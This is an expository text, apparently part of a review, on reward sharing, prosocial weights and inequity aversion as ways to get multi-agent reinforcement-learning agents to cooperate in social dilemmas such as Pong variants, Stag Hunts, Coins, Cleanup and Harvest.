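A common reward, which removes the conflict of interest, clearly did best in Gift Refinement and the open orchard. In Clean Up, however, agents with half-shared rewards collected almost twice as much as agents with a common reward. The gap is large even though the half-shared runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 340. Guo and colleagues suspect that the cause is credit assignment, already a problem with shared rewards in the 1990s, since seven agents share the reward for every apple.

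## 2017: agents rewarded for their partners' payoffs

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles on opposite sides of the screen and try to hit a ball past each other. The player who scores receives a reward of 1, and the player who concedes receives −1. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the scorer's reward with a number ρ, kept the conceding player's reward at −1, and trained pairs of learners with different fixed values of ρ between −1 and 1. When ρ is 1, the game is ordinary Pong. When ρ is −1, both players receive −1 whenever the ball goes out, so they do best to keep it in play.

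An independent deep Q-network controlled each paddle. Each network received only screen images and learned for 12.5 million time steps. Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that their combined size was the same for every ρ, because stronger rewards alone could have changed the behaviour.

With ρ at 1, the agents learned to serve quickly and to bounce the ball off the walls at sharp angles. With ρ at −1, they kept the ball in play for a long time and hit it straight across. In the steadiest rallies, both paddles stayed at the top edge, where a random move could push them in only one direction. The agents also stopped serving, because a rally could only end in a penalty. A new rally began only when a random move served the ball, which took about 400 steps on average.

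The agents avoided serving whenever ρ was 0 or below, but rallies became much longer only at −0.75. At −0.5, two players who never miss do best to keep the ball in play forever, but players who expect to miss soon have a reason to compete, because the one who scores loses 0.5 and the other loses 1.

Ordinary Pong is not a social dilemma, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. The collective return is 0 however they play, so the long rallies did not improve it. Tampuu and colleagues had changed the rewards, which gave the agents a different game. In a 2015 version of the study, they suggested that a restricted mode of Outlaw, a shooting game, would come closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they did not test it. Sharing Pong's original rewards, with each player receiving half of its own and half of its opponent's, would not have produced long rallies, because every point would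 be worth 0 to both players and neither would have anything to learn from.

### A share of the partner's reward

In games where both players can gain, sharing has more to offer. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents on what they called a prosocial reward:

U_i = (1 − w) · R_i + w · R_j

The shaping term F = w · (R_j − R_i) is added to the agent's own reward, R_i, where R_j is its partner's reward and w is the prosociality weight. An agent with a weight of 0 is selfish, one with a weight of 0.5 values both rewards equally, and one with a weight of 1 ignores its own reward. Unlike a bonus for sharing, this term doesn't require the designer to work out which actions count as cooperation, but the agent needs access to its partner's reward.

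With a weight of up to 0.5 on its partner's reward, an agent gives up some of its own reward only if the pair's total rises. Above 0.5, it can lower the total by giving up more than its partner gains. At 0.8, for example, it would give up 3 so that its partner gains 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore used only 0 and 0.5 in their experiments.

They wanted to know whether it helps to make just one agent prosocial, since a designer may not control the other. They studied the Stag Hunt, where the good equilibrium already exists but is hard to reach. In their version, hunting together gives each player 2, foraging gives 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone gives some lower amount (−4 in the table).

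| Outcome for the agent | Reward if selfish | Reward with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt | 2 | 2 |
| It hunts alone | −4 | −1.5 |
| It forages while its partner hunts | 1 | −1.5 |
| Both forage | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that its partner hunts. For a selfish agent, hunting is worth 2p − 4(1 − p), or 6p − 4, and foraging is worth 1, so it hunts only if p is at least 5/6, about 0.83. For the prosocial agent, hunting is worth 3.5p − 1.5 and foraging is worth 1 − 2.5p, so the threshold falls to about 0.42. Hunting alone is less bad for this agent because its partner still collects 1. Foraging is riskier because the partner may be hunting alone.

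With the usual letters for the payoffs, where R is now the payoff for joint hunting, the threshold is

p* = [(P − S) − w · (T − S)] / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

so it falls in a straight line as w rises.

To see how this affects learning, Peysakhovich and Lerer considered players who choose the best reply to their current belief. Each player raises its belief when its partner hunts and lowers it when its partner forages. If both start above their thresholds, both hunt, which raises their beliefs and keeps them hunting. If both start below, they settle into foraging. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on how fast each updates its belief. Game theorists call the set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium its basin of attraction.

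Suppose each player's starting belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The thresholds of 0.83 and 0.42 then give these chances:

| Prosocial agents in the pair | Both start above, and hunt | Both start below, and forage | Depends on the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 69% | 28% |
| One | 10% | 35% | 56% |
| Both | 34% | 17% | 49% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the share of starting points that are certain to end in foraging. Most of the starting points that leave this group move into the undecided group, so the benefit depends heavily on how the two players learn.

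Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's weight always enlarges the basin of joint hunting. They also proved that one agent can guarantee joint hunting if its weight exceeds (P − S) / (T − S), because hunting is then its best choice whatever its partner does. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, this weight is 1/3. An agent with a weight of 0.5 therefore always hunts, and a selfish partner learns that hunting earns it 4 and foraging only 3. In the version with −4, the required weight is 1, so even an agent that values both rewards equally will forage if it is pessimistic enough.

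The proof relies on both players preferring joint hunting to every other outcome. A prosocial agent that leads its partner towards the stag is therefore leading both of them towards the outcome they prefer, so the agent benefits even when its designer cares only about the reward it receives from the environment.

### When one prosocial agent was not enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested this in the matrix game, varying the penalty for hunting alone. Their agents learned by policy gradient, which adjusts action probabilities directly instead of estimating each action's value. Selfish pairs did badly when the penalty was large. Having one prosocial agent in the pair helped almost as much as having two, although neither guaranteed joint hunting.

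They then put five agents on a network. In each round, an agent chose to hunt or forage and played that one move against every neighbour. In a star network, where four agents were connected only to a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. When all five were connected to one another, making one agent prosocial had little effect, because each of the others also played against three other neighbours.

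A second game for five players went worse. Each player chose an effort e_i from 0 to 5 and received

A · (smallest effort in the group) − e_i

where A is a multiplier. The best equilibrium is for everyone to choose 5, but any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Even with five prosocial agents and a high multiplier, the groups coordinated poorly.

Rewarding agents for the others' payoffs helps little here. Let A be 3, and suppose everyone chooses an effort of 2, so each player receives 4. If one player raises its effort to 3, the smallest effort is still 2, so that player receives 3 and the others still receive 4. The group's total payoff falls by 1, so an agent rewarded only for that total won't raise its effort alone either. The players have to raise their efforts together, and a prosocial reward gives them no information about when the others will do so.

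Peysakhovich and Lerer also built three games on a 5-by-5 grid, in which deep neural networks learned from images of the board:

- In the Markov Stag Hunt, a plant is worth 1 to the agent that picks it. If both agents step on the stag together, each receives 5, but an agent that does so alone pays a penalty. The stag moves towards whichever agent is nearer.
- In Harvest, which differs from the orchard game of the same name, a young plant is worth 1 to the agent that picks it. If the agents let it mature first, picking it gives 2 to both. Waiting is risky because the other agent may take the plant early.
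- In Escalation, both agents receive 1 each time they step together onto a marked square, and the marker then moves to a neighbouring square. If one agent stops following the marker, the other pays a penalty that grows with the number of steps they have completed.

They adapted Tampuu and colleagues' two-player Pong into a fourth game, Escalation Pong. Each hit gives both players a reward of 1. When one player misses the ball, the game ends and the other player receives a penalty proportional to the number of hits so far. A player who stops cooperating therefore hurts the other, as in a Stag Hunt.

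Prosocial rewards generally raised the environment's payoff to the agent under the designer's control. In both Escalation games, this payoff varied smoothly with the risk and with the number of prosocial agents. Two agents in these games can learn to extend their cooperation one step at a time, without having to discover a long streak all at once.

One prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer trace this to what agents experience while they are still moving at random. In Harvest, they often pick a mature plant by accident, and if one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the agent being chased is likely to step on the stag before its partner gets there, so it gets the penalty and learns to avoid the stag, even if it is prosocial. When both are prosocial, the partner also has a reason to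 come and help. In another version, the stag ran away from the agents, and they never learned to hunt it because they so rarely reached it together. A bonus for joint captures in Wolfpack would have the same problem.

### The weight depends on the game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer needs the weight to create a cooperative equilibrium. With the same payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 and two prosocial players, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 4(1 − w). Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4w, because the partner receives 4, and defecting is worth 1. Cooperation is better in both cases once w exceeds 0.25.

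If the temptation T rises from 4 to 5, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5(1 − w), so cooperating is better only if w exceeds 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is worth 5w, so there a weight above 0.2 is enough. At a weight of 0.3, which removed the dilemma when T was 4, the agents now learn from payoffs of 3, 1.5, 3.5 and 1, which make the game Chicken. In its pure-strategy equilibria, one player cooperates and the other defects, and their environment payoffs are 0 and 5 respectively.

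The general conditions are:

- Mutual cooperation is stable if w > (T − R) / (T − S).
- Mutual defection is unstable if w > (P − S) / (T − S).

The numerators are greed and fear. The denominator is the gap between what an exploiter and its victim receive.

| Game | R, S, T, P | w that makes mutual cooperation stable | w that makes mutual defection unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | above 0.25 | above 0.25 |
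| Prisoner's Dilemma, higher temptation | 3, 0, 5, 1 | above 0.4 | above 0.2 |
| Chicken | 3, 1, 4, 0 | above 0.33 | any |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 0, 3, 1 | any | above 0.33 |
| Stag Hunt, higher risk | 2, −4, 1, 1 | any | none below 1 |

A weight of 0.5 would work in the first four games. One drawback of using it everywhere, Peysakhovich and Lerer point out, is that when an agent has little effect on others, their payoffs mostly add variation to its reward that it can't control, which may slow learning. Team rewards had caused this credit assignment problem in the 1990s, along with lazy agents.

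A designer who wants the smallest sufficient weight needs to know the payoffs, which in a Markov game are averages over long patterns of behaviour. These payoffs also change with the environment. In Gathering, for example, a weight that is just large enough when apples are plentiful may be too small when they become scarce.

### How much sharing a game requires

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, had already worked out how to calculate the smallest sufficient weight for many games. They add a fraction of the group's total to each player's payoff:

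r_i = R_i + λ · (R_1 + … + R_n)

The selfishness level is the smallest λ (written α in the original paper) at which some outcome with the highest possible total payoff becomes an equilibrium. With two players, the adjusted payoff is the prosocial reward on a different scale, with w = λ / (1 + 2λ).

When a single outcome has the highest total payoff, the selfishness level equals the largest ratio of a player's gain to the group's loss among all profitable deviations from that outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, a defector gains 1 while the total falls from 6 to 4, so the level is 0.5. With T = 5, the defector gains 2 while the total falls from 6 to 5, so the level is 2. On this scale, the second game requires four times as much concern for the group, although w rises only from 0.25 to 0.4.

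Adding players can raise or lower the selfishness level, depending on the game. In a public goods game, players pay into a fund, which an authority doubles and divides equally among them. With n players, one who keeps back 1 gains 1 − 2/n and reduces the group's total payoff by 1, so the level is 0 with two players, 0.5 with four and 0.8 with ten. In Apt and Schäfer's Prisoner's Dilemma for n players, a cooperator helps every other player, so each defection reduces the total payoff by more in a larger group. If a cooperator gives up 1 and each of the others gains 3, the level falls from 0.5 with two players to 0.125 with four.

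The level is infinite for some games, including their version of the tragedy of the commons, in which a player can take any amount. Near the best outcome, a player who takes slightly more gains roughly in proportion to the extra amount, while the group loses only in proportion to its square. The ratio of gain to loss therefore grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks, so no weight short of a fully shared reward makes the best outcome exactly stable, though a high weight may still bring the players close to it.

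The selfishness level requires only that the best outcome be one of the equilibria. By that test, a Stag Hunt needs no sharing, even though selfish learners often end up foraging. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, set a stricter test, under which cooperating must be each player's best choice whatever the others do. In their scheme, every player keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The largest share that passes the test is the self-interest level.

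It is 3/4 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 for Chicken and the Stag Hunt. With two players, s is 1 − w, so these values correspond to weights of 0.25 and 0.33, the higher threshold in each row of the table. The Stag Hunt with a payoff of −4 does not meet their definition of a social dilemma, because a player who switches from foraging to hunting alone lowers the group's total payoff.

Reward transfer also differs from shaping in that one player gives up the reward another receives. A prosocial agent calculates its extra reward internally, and its partner loses nothing. Willis and colleagues have the players sign a binding agreement to transfer part of their rewards to each other. They argue that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt a prosocial reward, but can benefit from a contract that changes how its partners behave. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who keep slightly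 less than 3/4 of their payoffs both cooperate and end up with 3 each.

With more players, it matters who shares with whom. Suppose that defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating creates a total of 3 for the others. Each player keeps a fraction s of its own payoff and splits the rest equally among the other players. With three players, a cooperator gets back (1 − s)/2 of every unit it creates, so cooperating is better than defecting if 3(1 − s)/2 exceeds s, which requires players to keep less than 3/5 of their payoffs. With ten players, they must keep less than 1/4.

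But if each cooperator helps only one particular player, that player can send its whole transfer back to the cooperator. Everyone can then keep 3/4, whatever the group's size. Agents that put a single prosociality weight on the average of all the other rewards can't take advantage of this structure.

### Measuring the threshold by training

A Markov game has no payoff table from which to calculate the threshold, so in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) the same four researchers estimated it by training agents with different amounts of reward sharing. They began with one selfish agent and added the others one at a time. They then lowered the share each agent kept, in stages of 9,000 episodes, until all rewards counted equally. Their estimate is the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured.

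They started from selfish policies to make the test hard. If agents that have already learned to overharvest start cooperating at a given share, learning probably leads to cooperation from other starting points too. The gradual changes also gave agents a chance to learn the basic skills before they had to deal with six others.

Without reward sharing, groups of two to four selfish agents managed an apple orchard well in all five runs, but with five to seven agents the harvest collapsed. As the group grows, each agent bears a smaller share of the loss from slower regrowth, so it has more incentive to overharvest.

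In one of the environments with seven agents, the total reward averaged 208 when agents kept 46% of their own rewards and 295 when they kept 33%. It rose to 540 at 29%, and further sharing brought no improvement. An agent that keeps 29% weights its own reward two and a half times as heavily as that of any other agent. The weight seems to have a threshold in this environment, as it does in the matrix games.

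The estimate also depends on the learning algorithm, because agents may fail to learn how to cooperate even when the incentives are right. Training continued from one stage to the next, so the agents had practised for longer when they kept 29% than when they kept 33%, which could explain part of the jump. A designer also has to repeat the procedure for every new environment. Since 2018, some researchers have instead adjusted the mixing weights during training.

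### Exploiting a fixed prosocial agent

These thresholds for the Prisoner's Dilemma assume that both players share. If only one does, its partner can exploit it, as can happen when only one agent receives a bonus for cooperating. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 and a weight of 0.5, the prosocial agent's learning reward against a defector is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. More training will not help it, because cooperating already maximizes its learning reward.

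A smaller weight does not solve the problem. With T = 5 and a weight of 0.3, the agent's best reply is to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. This is the opposite of tit-for-tat, and it lets defectors exploit the agent.

Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledged that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a social dilemma. They had proposed a remedy a few months earlier. In the revised version of that work, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) kept the shared reward for training but let the agent decide during play whether to act on what it had learned. They called the method approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT).

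The designer first trains two pairs of policies. One pair learns from the sum of both players' rewards, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.5, and this produces a cooperative policy. The other pair learns selfishly, which produces a defecting policy. In a new game with an unknown partner, the agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each step, it compares its partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen. It simulates the rest of the game from both actions, with both players cooperating from then on, and estimates how much the partner has gained by deviating.
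3. It adds these gains up. While the total stays below a set limit, it goes on cooperating.
4. When the total passes the limit, it switches to the defecting policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. It then clears the total and returns to cooperation.

Suppose the partner has gained 4 by deviating, and the designer wants it to lose more than 1.5 times that gain, so more than 6. If the partner earns 3 per step under mutual cooperation and 1 under mutual defection, it loses 2 for each step of punishment. Over three steps it would lose exactly 6, so the agent defects for four.

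Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that a partner who knows all this does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. The proof requires that mutual defection be bad enough to outweigh the largest possible gain from one deviation. It also assumes that the partner can do no better than defect while being punished.

### Cooperation with conditions

They tested the method in Coins, a game on a 5-by-5 grid. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table gives the row player's average score.

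| Player | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −56 | 68 |
| Defecting policy | 109 | 2 | 2 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 2 |

The cooperative policy did well with a copy of itself but lost 56 points against a defector. amTFT kept nearly all the benefit of cooperation and lost far less against a defector. It also made cooperation worthwhile for its partner, which scored 65 against it by cooperating and 32 by defecting. Some loss to defectors is unavoidable because amTFT tries to cooperate again after every punishment.

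Lerer and Peysakhovich adapted Grim from earlier work by Munoz de Cote and Littman. It defects forever once its partner takes an action that the cooperative policy would not have chosen. In Coins, a player can walk to a coin by many harmless routes, so Grim soon treated any partner as a defector. amTFT avoids this mistake because it measures how much extra reward the partner gained, and a harmless change of route adds nothing to that total.

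The results were similar in a version of Pong where a player gains 1 point for scoring and loses 2 when the opponent scores. Two cooperative policies lost about 1 point each per game, two defecting policies lost 7 each, and two amTFT agents lost 2 each. Against a defector, the cooperative policy lost 26 points and amTFT lost 11.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also let a new selfish agent learn Coins against each fixed policy. The agent learned to exploit the cooperative policy, but against amTFT it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than two selfish learners would have. They could not repeat this test in Pong because training became unstable.

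Switching policies requires more than a fixed reward does. The agent has to observe its partner's actions, know how the game rewards those actions, and run many simulations during play. The designer also has to decide what counts as cooperation. Maximising the sum of the payoffs is a natural choice in Coins, where the players are in the same position. In other games, the largest total may leave one player with almost nothing, or several outcomes may reach that total but divide it differently. Lerer and Peysakhovich left this problem open, but noted that designers could train the cooperative policy on another reward, such as one that penalises unequal outcomes.

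## 2018: inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

Economists already had a formula for penalising unequal outcomes. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt tried to explain a puzzle about public goods games, where players pay into a shared fund. Across the experiments they collected, 73% of the 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round. But when Fehr and Gächter let players pay to punish one another, about 80% contributed everything. Selfish players would contribute nothing in either game, because punishing someone in the last round costs money and earns nothing.

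Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people are inequity averse, which means that they will give up money to make an outcome more equal. If player i receives a payoff R_i in a game with N players, its utility is

U_i = R_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(R_j − R_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(R_i − R_j, 0)

Both sums run over all other players j. The weight α applies to disadvantageous inequity, when others have more than player i, and β to advantageous inequity, when they have less. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the penalties from growing with group size.

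With two players and a β of 0.5, a player who is ahead doesn't mind whether it keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. With a β of 1, it would throw a dollar away to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt thought this implausible and assumed β is below 1 and no larger than α. They set no upper limit on α. With an α of 4, a player who is behind will pay a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25. To match the results of bargaining experiments, they assumed that 10% of people have an α of 4 and that the rest are split equally among 0, 0.5 and 1. They assumed a β of 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30%, and 0.6 for the remaining 40%.

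In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the penalties only affect outcomes in which one player exploits the other. The exploiter gets 4 − 4β and the victim gets −4α. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable once β exceeds 0.25, the same threshold as for the prosociality weight. Mutual defection also stays stable, because a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 + 4α instead of 1. With β above 0.25, the game is thus a Stag Hunt, and any α above 0 makes cooperating riskier. A sufficiently prosocial agent, by contrast, cooperates even with a defector.

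Fehr and Schmidt also analyzed groups in which each dollar in the fund returns *a* dollars to every player, where *a* is less than 1. Without punishment, a player contributes nothing if *a* + β is below 1. If more than *a*(N − 1)/2 players meet this condition, nobody contributes, however much the others care about equality. With five players and an *a* of 0.5, two such players are enough. With punishment, a single inequity-averse player can be enough to keep everyone contributing, if it dislikes being behind enough to make its threat to punish credible.

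### From payoffs to streams of rewards

Hughes and colleagues (2018) wanted to use this formula in Markov games, where agents receive rewards at different times. If two agents take turns picking apples, a comparison at each step would put whichever agent had just picked one ahead, even though they collect equally many. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent j a smoothed reward trace, a running total in which old rewards gradually fade:

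e_j(t) = γλ · e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

Here r_j(t) is the environment's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a number the designer chooses. Agent i then learns from

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0)

Hughes and colleagues print the last term with e_j in both places. This must be a mistake, because it would leave agent i's own trace out of the comparison. The two penalties together form the shaping term F, and α, β and λ stay fixed during training. Each agent observes all agents' traces at every step.

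An α of 5 and a β of 0.05 gave the strongest results of the weights they tried. Suppose five agents have traces of 10, 2, 2, 2 and 2 at one step. The leader is 8 ahead of each of the others, so its penalty for that step is 0.05/4 × 32 = 0.4. Each of the others is 8 behind the leader and level with the rest, so its penalty is 5/4 × 8 = 10. If γλ is 0.9 and nobody receives any reward in the next step, every trace shrinks by a tenth, and the penalties fall to 0.36 and 9.

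Compared with the values that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for people, 5 is very high and 0.05 is very low, but the scales differ because the agents are penalized for the same inequality at every step as the traces fade. An extra apple adds 1 to an agent's trace at first, then γλ, then (γλ)², and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − γλ), or 20 if γλ is 0.95. If the agent stays ahead of everyone else, that apple leads to a total penalty of 20 × 0.05 = 1, which cancels the apple's reward (ignoring discounting).

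Hughes and colleagues tested the two kinds of aversion separately. They compared aversion to being ahead with guilt and aversion to being behind with envy, though both aversions are only terms in a formula. Below, a guilt-like agent has the β penalty and an envy-like agent has the α penalty.

They first checked in three small games that the penalties had the intended effects. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms, and one of them had a button:

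- In Dictate apples, the left room had all the apples, and the left agent could send those it had not yet eaten to the right room.
- In Give apples, the left room had twice as many apples as the right one. The left agent could add apples to the right room without losing any of its own.
- In Take apples, the left room again had twice as many, and the right agent could remove whatever the left agent had not yet eaten.

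Pressing the button never earned an agent apples, and selfish agents did not press it. Guilt-like agents pressed it much more often in the Give and Dictate games, even though in Dictate they could only lose apples by doing so. Envy-like agents pressed it in the Take game, where it reduced the other agent's apples without increasing their own.

### A river and an orchard

The main experiments used two five-agent games, Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent saw a square of 15 by 15 cells around itself and learned independently with the A3C algorithm. In A3C, one part of a neural network chooses actions while another estimates how much reward will follow. Many copies of each agent (here 24) play at the same time in separate copies of the game.

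In both games, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Agents can also fine each other with a beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's, and a miss changes neither.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and waste collects in a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. (The appendix gives a formula in which apples grow faster as waste increases, but this contradicts the main text and the purpose of the game.) Each episode begins with waste just above that level, so no apples grow until agents clean the river. On every step, new waste appears with a probability of one half, until it covers 40% of the river. Agents can remove waste with a second beam, but they get no reward for this and have to leave the apples to the others while they work.

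Harvest resembles the orchard game of Perolat and colleagues, but it uses fines instead of removal from play and has different regrowth rates. A missing apple regrows with a probability of 0.05 per step if there are three or more apples within two cells, 0.02 if there are two, and 0.005 if there is one. If there are none, it never regrows. Regrowth takes about 20 steps on average with three or more apples nearby and about 200 with one. The episode lasts 1,000 steps.

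Economists would call Cleanup a public goods dilemma, since agents must give up some reward to provide something for everyone. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which agents must avoid using up a resource they share. Hughes and colleagues call both games intertemporal social dilemmas, because defecting is the best choice in the short run and the damage only appears later. They used Schelling diagrams to confirm that both games are social dilemmas.

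### Which aversion helped in which game

Selfish A3C agents did badly in both games. Each kind of aversion helped mainly in one of them:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt-like | large improvement, if most of the group is guilt-like | small improvement with five out of five |
| Envy-like | no improvement | large improvement even with one out of five, but heavy losses to fines |

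In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt-like penalty settled into a pattern where two agents consistently removed large amounts of waste. These groups collected many more apples than groups of selfish agents did, without relying on fines. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent that is ahead soon learns to reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others. In Harvest, the same penalty gave a noisier signal because whether an agent was ahead depended on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changed quickly.

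A single envy-like agent could protect the orchard in Harvest because it had a reason to fine the others. If the traces are again 10, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and an envy-like agent with a trace of 2 fines the leader, the leader's trace drops to −40 and the envy-like agent's to 1, ignoring fading. The envy-like agent is now 1 behind each of three agents, so its penalty falls from 10 to 3.75. It gives up 1 unit of reward to reduce its penalty by 6.25 in that step alone, whereas a selfish agent in the same position would only lose the 1.

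The target would have to pick 50 extra apples to make up for one fine, so overharvesting quickly stops being worthwhile. An agent gives up so little reward to fine another that even mild envy could make the threat credible. In Fehr and Schmidt's public goods game, a lone enforcer among five players needs an α of only about 0.09 if punishing costs a fiftieth of what the target loses. However, their enforcer must also be willing to contribute, which requires some aversion to being ahead, and the envy-like agents in Harvest had no penalty for being ahead.

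Fines were the main drawback. Each one lowers the collective return by 51, so a group that picks 1,000 apples and issues ten fines ends up with a return of 490. Hughes and colleagues found that envy-like agents lost a huge share of their harvest this way, called the resulting cooperation "grossly inefficient", and compared it with laboratory games in which people also spend heavily on punishment.

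In Cleanup, envy did not help. Fining agents that stay among the apples makes free-riding less attractive, but it does not clean the river, and agents may learn to avoid the beam without learning to clean.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) lists a final collective reward of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for inequity-averse agents, against 89 and 485 for selfish A3C agents. The comparison is only approximate, since the inequity aversion figures come from the earlier study and the A3C figures from Jaques and colleagues' own runs.

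Jaques and colleagues also explain that both studies left out runs of Harvest in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Such a group can score very well because one fewer agent is eating the apples. Excluding these runs keeps a learning failure from counting as cooperation, but the averages then describe only groups in which every agent learned to harvest.

### An early warning

Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion changes the payoffs and also helps with temporal credit assignment, the problem of connecting actions with their distant consequences. In Harvest, an agent that takes one of the last apples in a patch gains 1 immediately, but apples regrow more slowly over the next few hundred steps. If the discount factor is 0.99, an apple 200 steps away is worth only about 0.13 to the agent. By then, the agent and its neighbours have taken hundreds of other actions, so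 it is hard to learn which one caused the shortage.

The inequity penalties arrive much sooner. A guilt-like agent that takes too much gets ahead of the others within a few steps and is penalized immediately. An envy-like agent falls behind as soon as another agent takes too much, so it has a reason to fine the offender while the offence is recent. Hughes and colleagues call this an "early warning system".

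To test whether timing mattered, they delivered the penalties late. With a delay, guilt-like penalties no longer improved the collective return in Cleanup. In Harvest, envy-like penalties no longer led to effective policing, and the group lost the extra apples that policing had brought.

They don't show that the penalties work by solving the credit assignment problem, because a delay would spoil almost any shaping term. Suppose a designer gave agents a bonus of 2 for each piece of waste they removed. The bonus would work by making cleaning more rewarding. But if it arrived 200 steps later, it would probably fail too, because the agents would struggle to learn what they had done to earn it.

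Better foresight alone would not solve these dilemmas. In Cleanup, an agent that understood every consequence of its actions would still do better by staying in the field while others cleaned. The penalties must therefore also change agents' incentives, as Hughes and colleagues accept. A potential-based version of the penalties could help separate this effect from that of early warning, since it would give agents early information without changing the equilibria. If it failed where the ordinary penalties succeeded, their success would be due mostly to the change in payoffs.

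A calculation in their appendix also suggests that the size of the penalty matters. (The appendix swaps the two letters, using α for guilt and β for envy, but they keep their usual meanings here.) Suppose that over a short period each cooperator earns c and each defector earns d, which is more. If x of the N agents cooperate, a guilt-like defector ends up with

d − β · (d − c) · x / N

Hughes and colleagues conclude that cooperating can then be the better choice, as long as enough others cooperate. But this requires β · x / N to be greater than 1, so β must be above 1. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such values, and 0.05 is far below 1. The smoothed traces may raise the effective weight enough, because the agent is penalized repeatedly for the same lead. By the earlier estimate, a β of 0.05 has the effect of a weight above 1 once γλ exceeds 0.95.

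For envy, Hughes and colleagues assume in the appendix that fines hurt defectors more than cooperators, which implies that some agents will cooperate. They give two reasons for the assumption. In Harvest, keeping away from an agent that fines others may itself be cooperative, because it spreads the harvesters out. Agents that issue fines may also avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation.

The argument also depends on what the agents learn first. In Harvest, they soon learn to pick apples too fast, so an envy-like agent has offenders to fine early. In Cleanup, no apples appear until someone cleans, so several agents may already be cleaning when the first inequalities arise. Guilt-like penalties can then keep them cleaning.

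### What the designer still has to know

Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilt-like agents are "quite exploitable". They write in one place that such agents must make up a large proportion of the group, and in another that the whole group must be guilt-like. Either way, a few selfish agents can free-ride on the others' work.

In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a guilt-like player stops cooperating when its partner defects, but in larger groups an agent compares itself with each of the others separately. Suppose three free riders have traces of 10 and two cleaners have traces of 4 and 0. The cleaner with 4 receives a penalty of 0.05 for being ahead of the other cleaner, even though all three free riders are ahead of it. If the free riders are selfish, they receive no penalty.

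A reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues asked whom the method was for. A designer who controls all the agents could train them on their joint reward, while one who controls only some would make those agents open to exploitation by the rest. Hughes and colleagues answer in their appendix that training on a joint reward assumes away their question of how cooperation can emerge among individuals. They add that a joint reward becomes a noisier signal as the group grows, and that agents may not have access to it, for instance because of privacy. Inequity aversion has the same privacy problem, because each agent has to see the smoothed rewards of all the others.

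Jaques and colleagues object to this requirement and propose rewarding agents for influencing what others do, which requires agents to see only each other's actions. One version of their method scored 392 in Cleanup and another scored 1,073 in Harvest, each beating inequity aversion, but no single version beat it in both games.

They also tested a prosocial reward, in which each agent received its own reward plus a fixed fraction of everyone else's. This raised the collective reward in both games, with the best results at a fraction of 0.85, but individual rewards were extremely unequal. In every Cleanup solution with a collective reward above 20, at least one agent's reward was zero or negative. A designer who cares how the apples are divided therefore has a reason to penalise inequality as well as share rewards.

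The right penalty also depends on the game, so a designer has to know whether agents should do more of something, as in Cleanup, or less of something, as in Harvest. Envy would bring no benefit in Cleanup, and guilt would bring only a little in Harvest. Another reviewer doubted that the results would hold beyond the selected games and settings. Two games are too few to tell, especially when each kind of aversion works well in only one of them.

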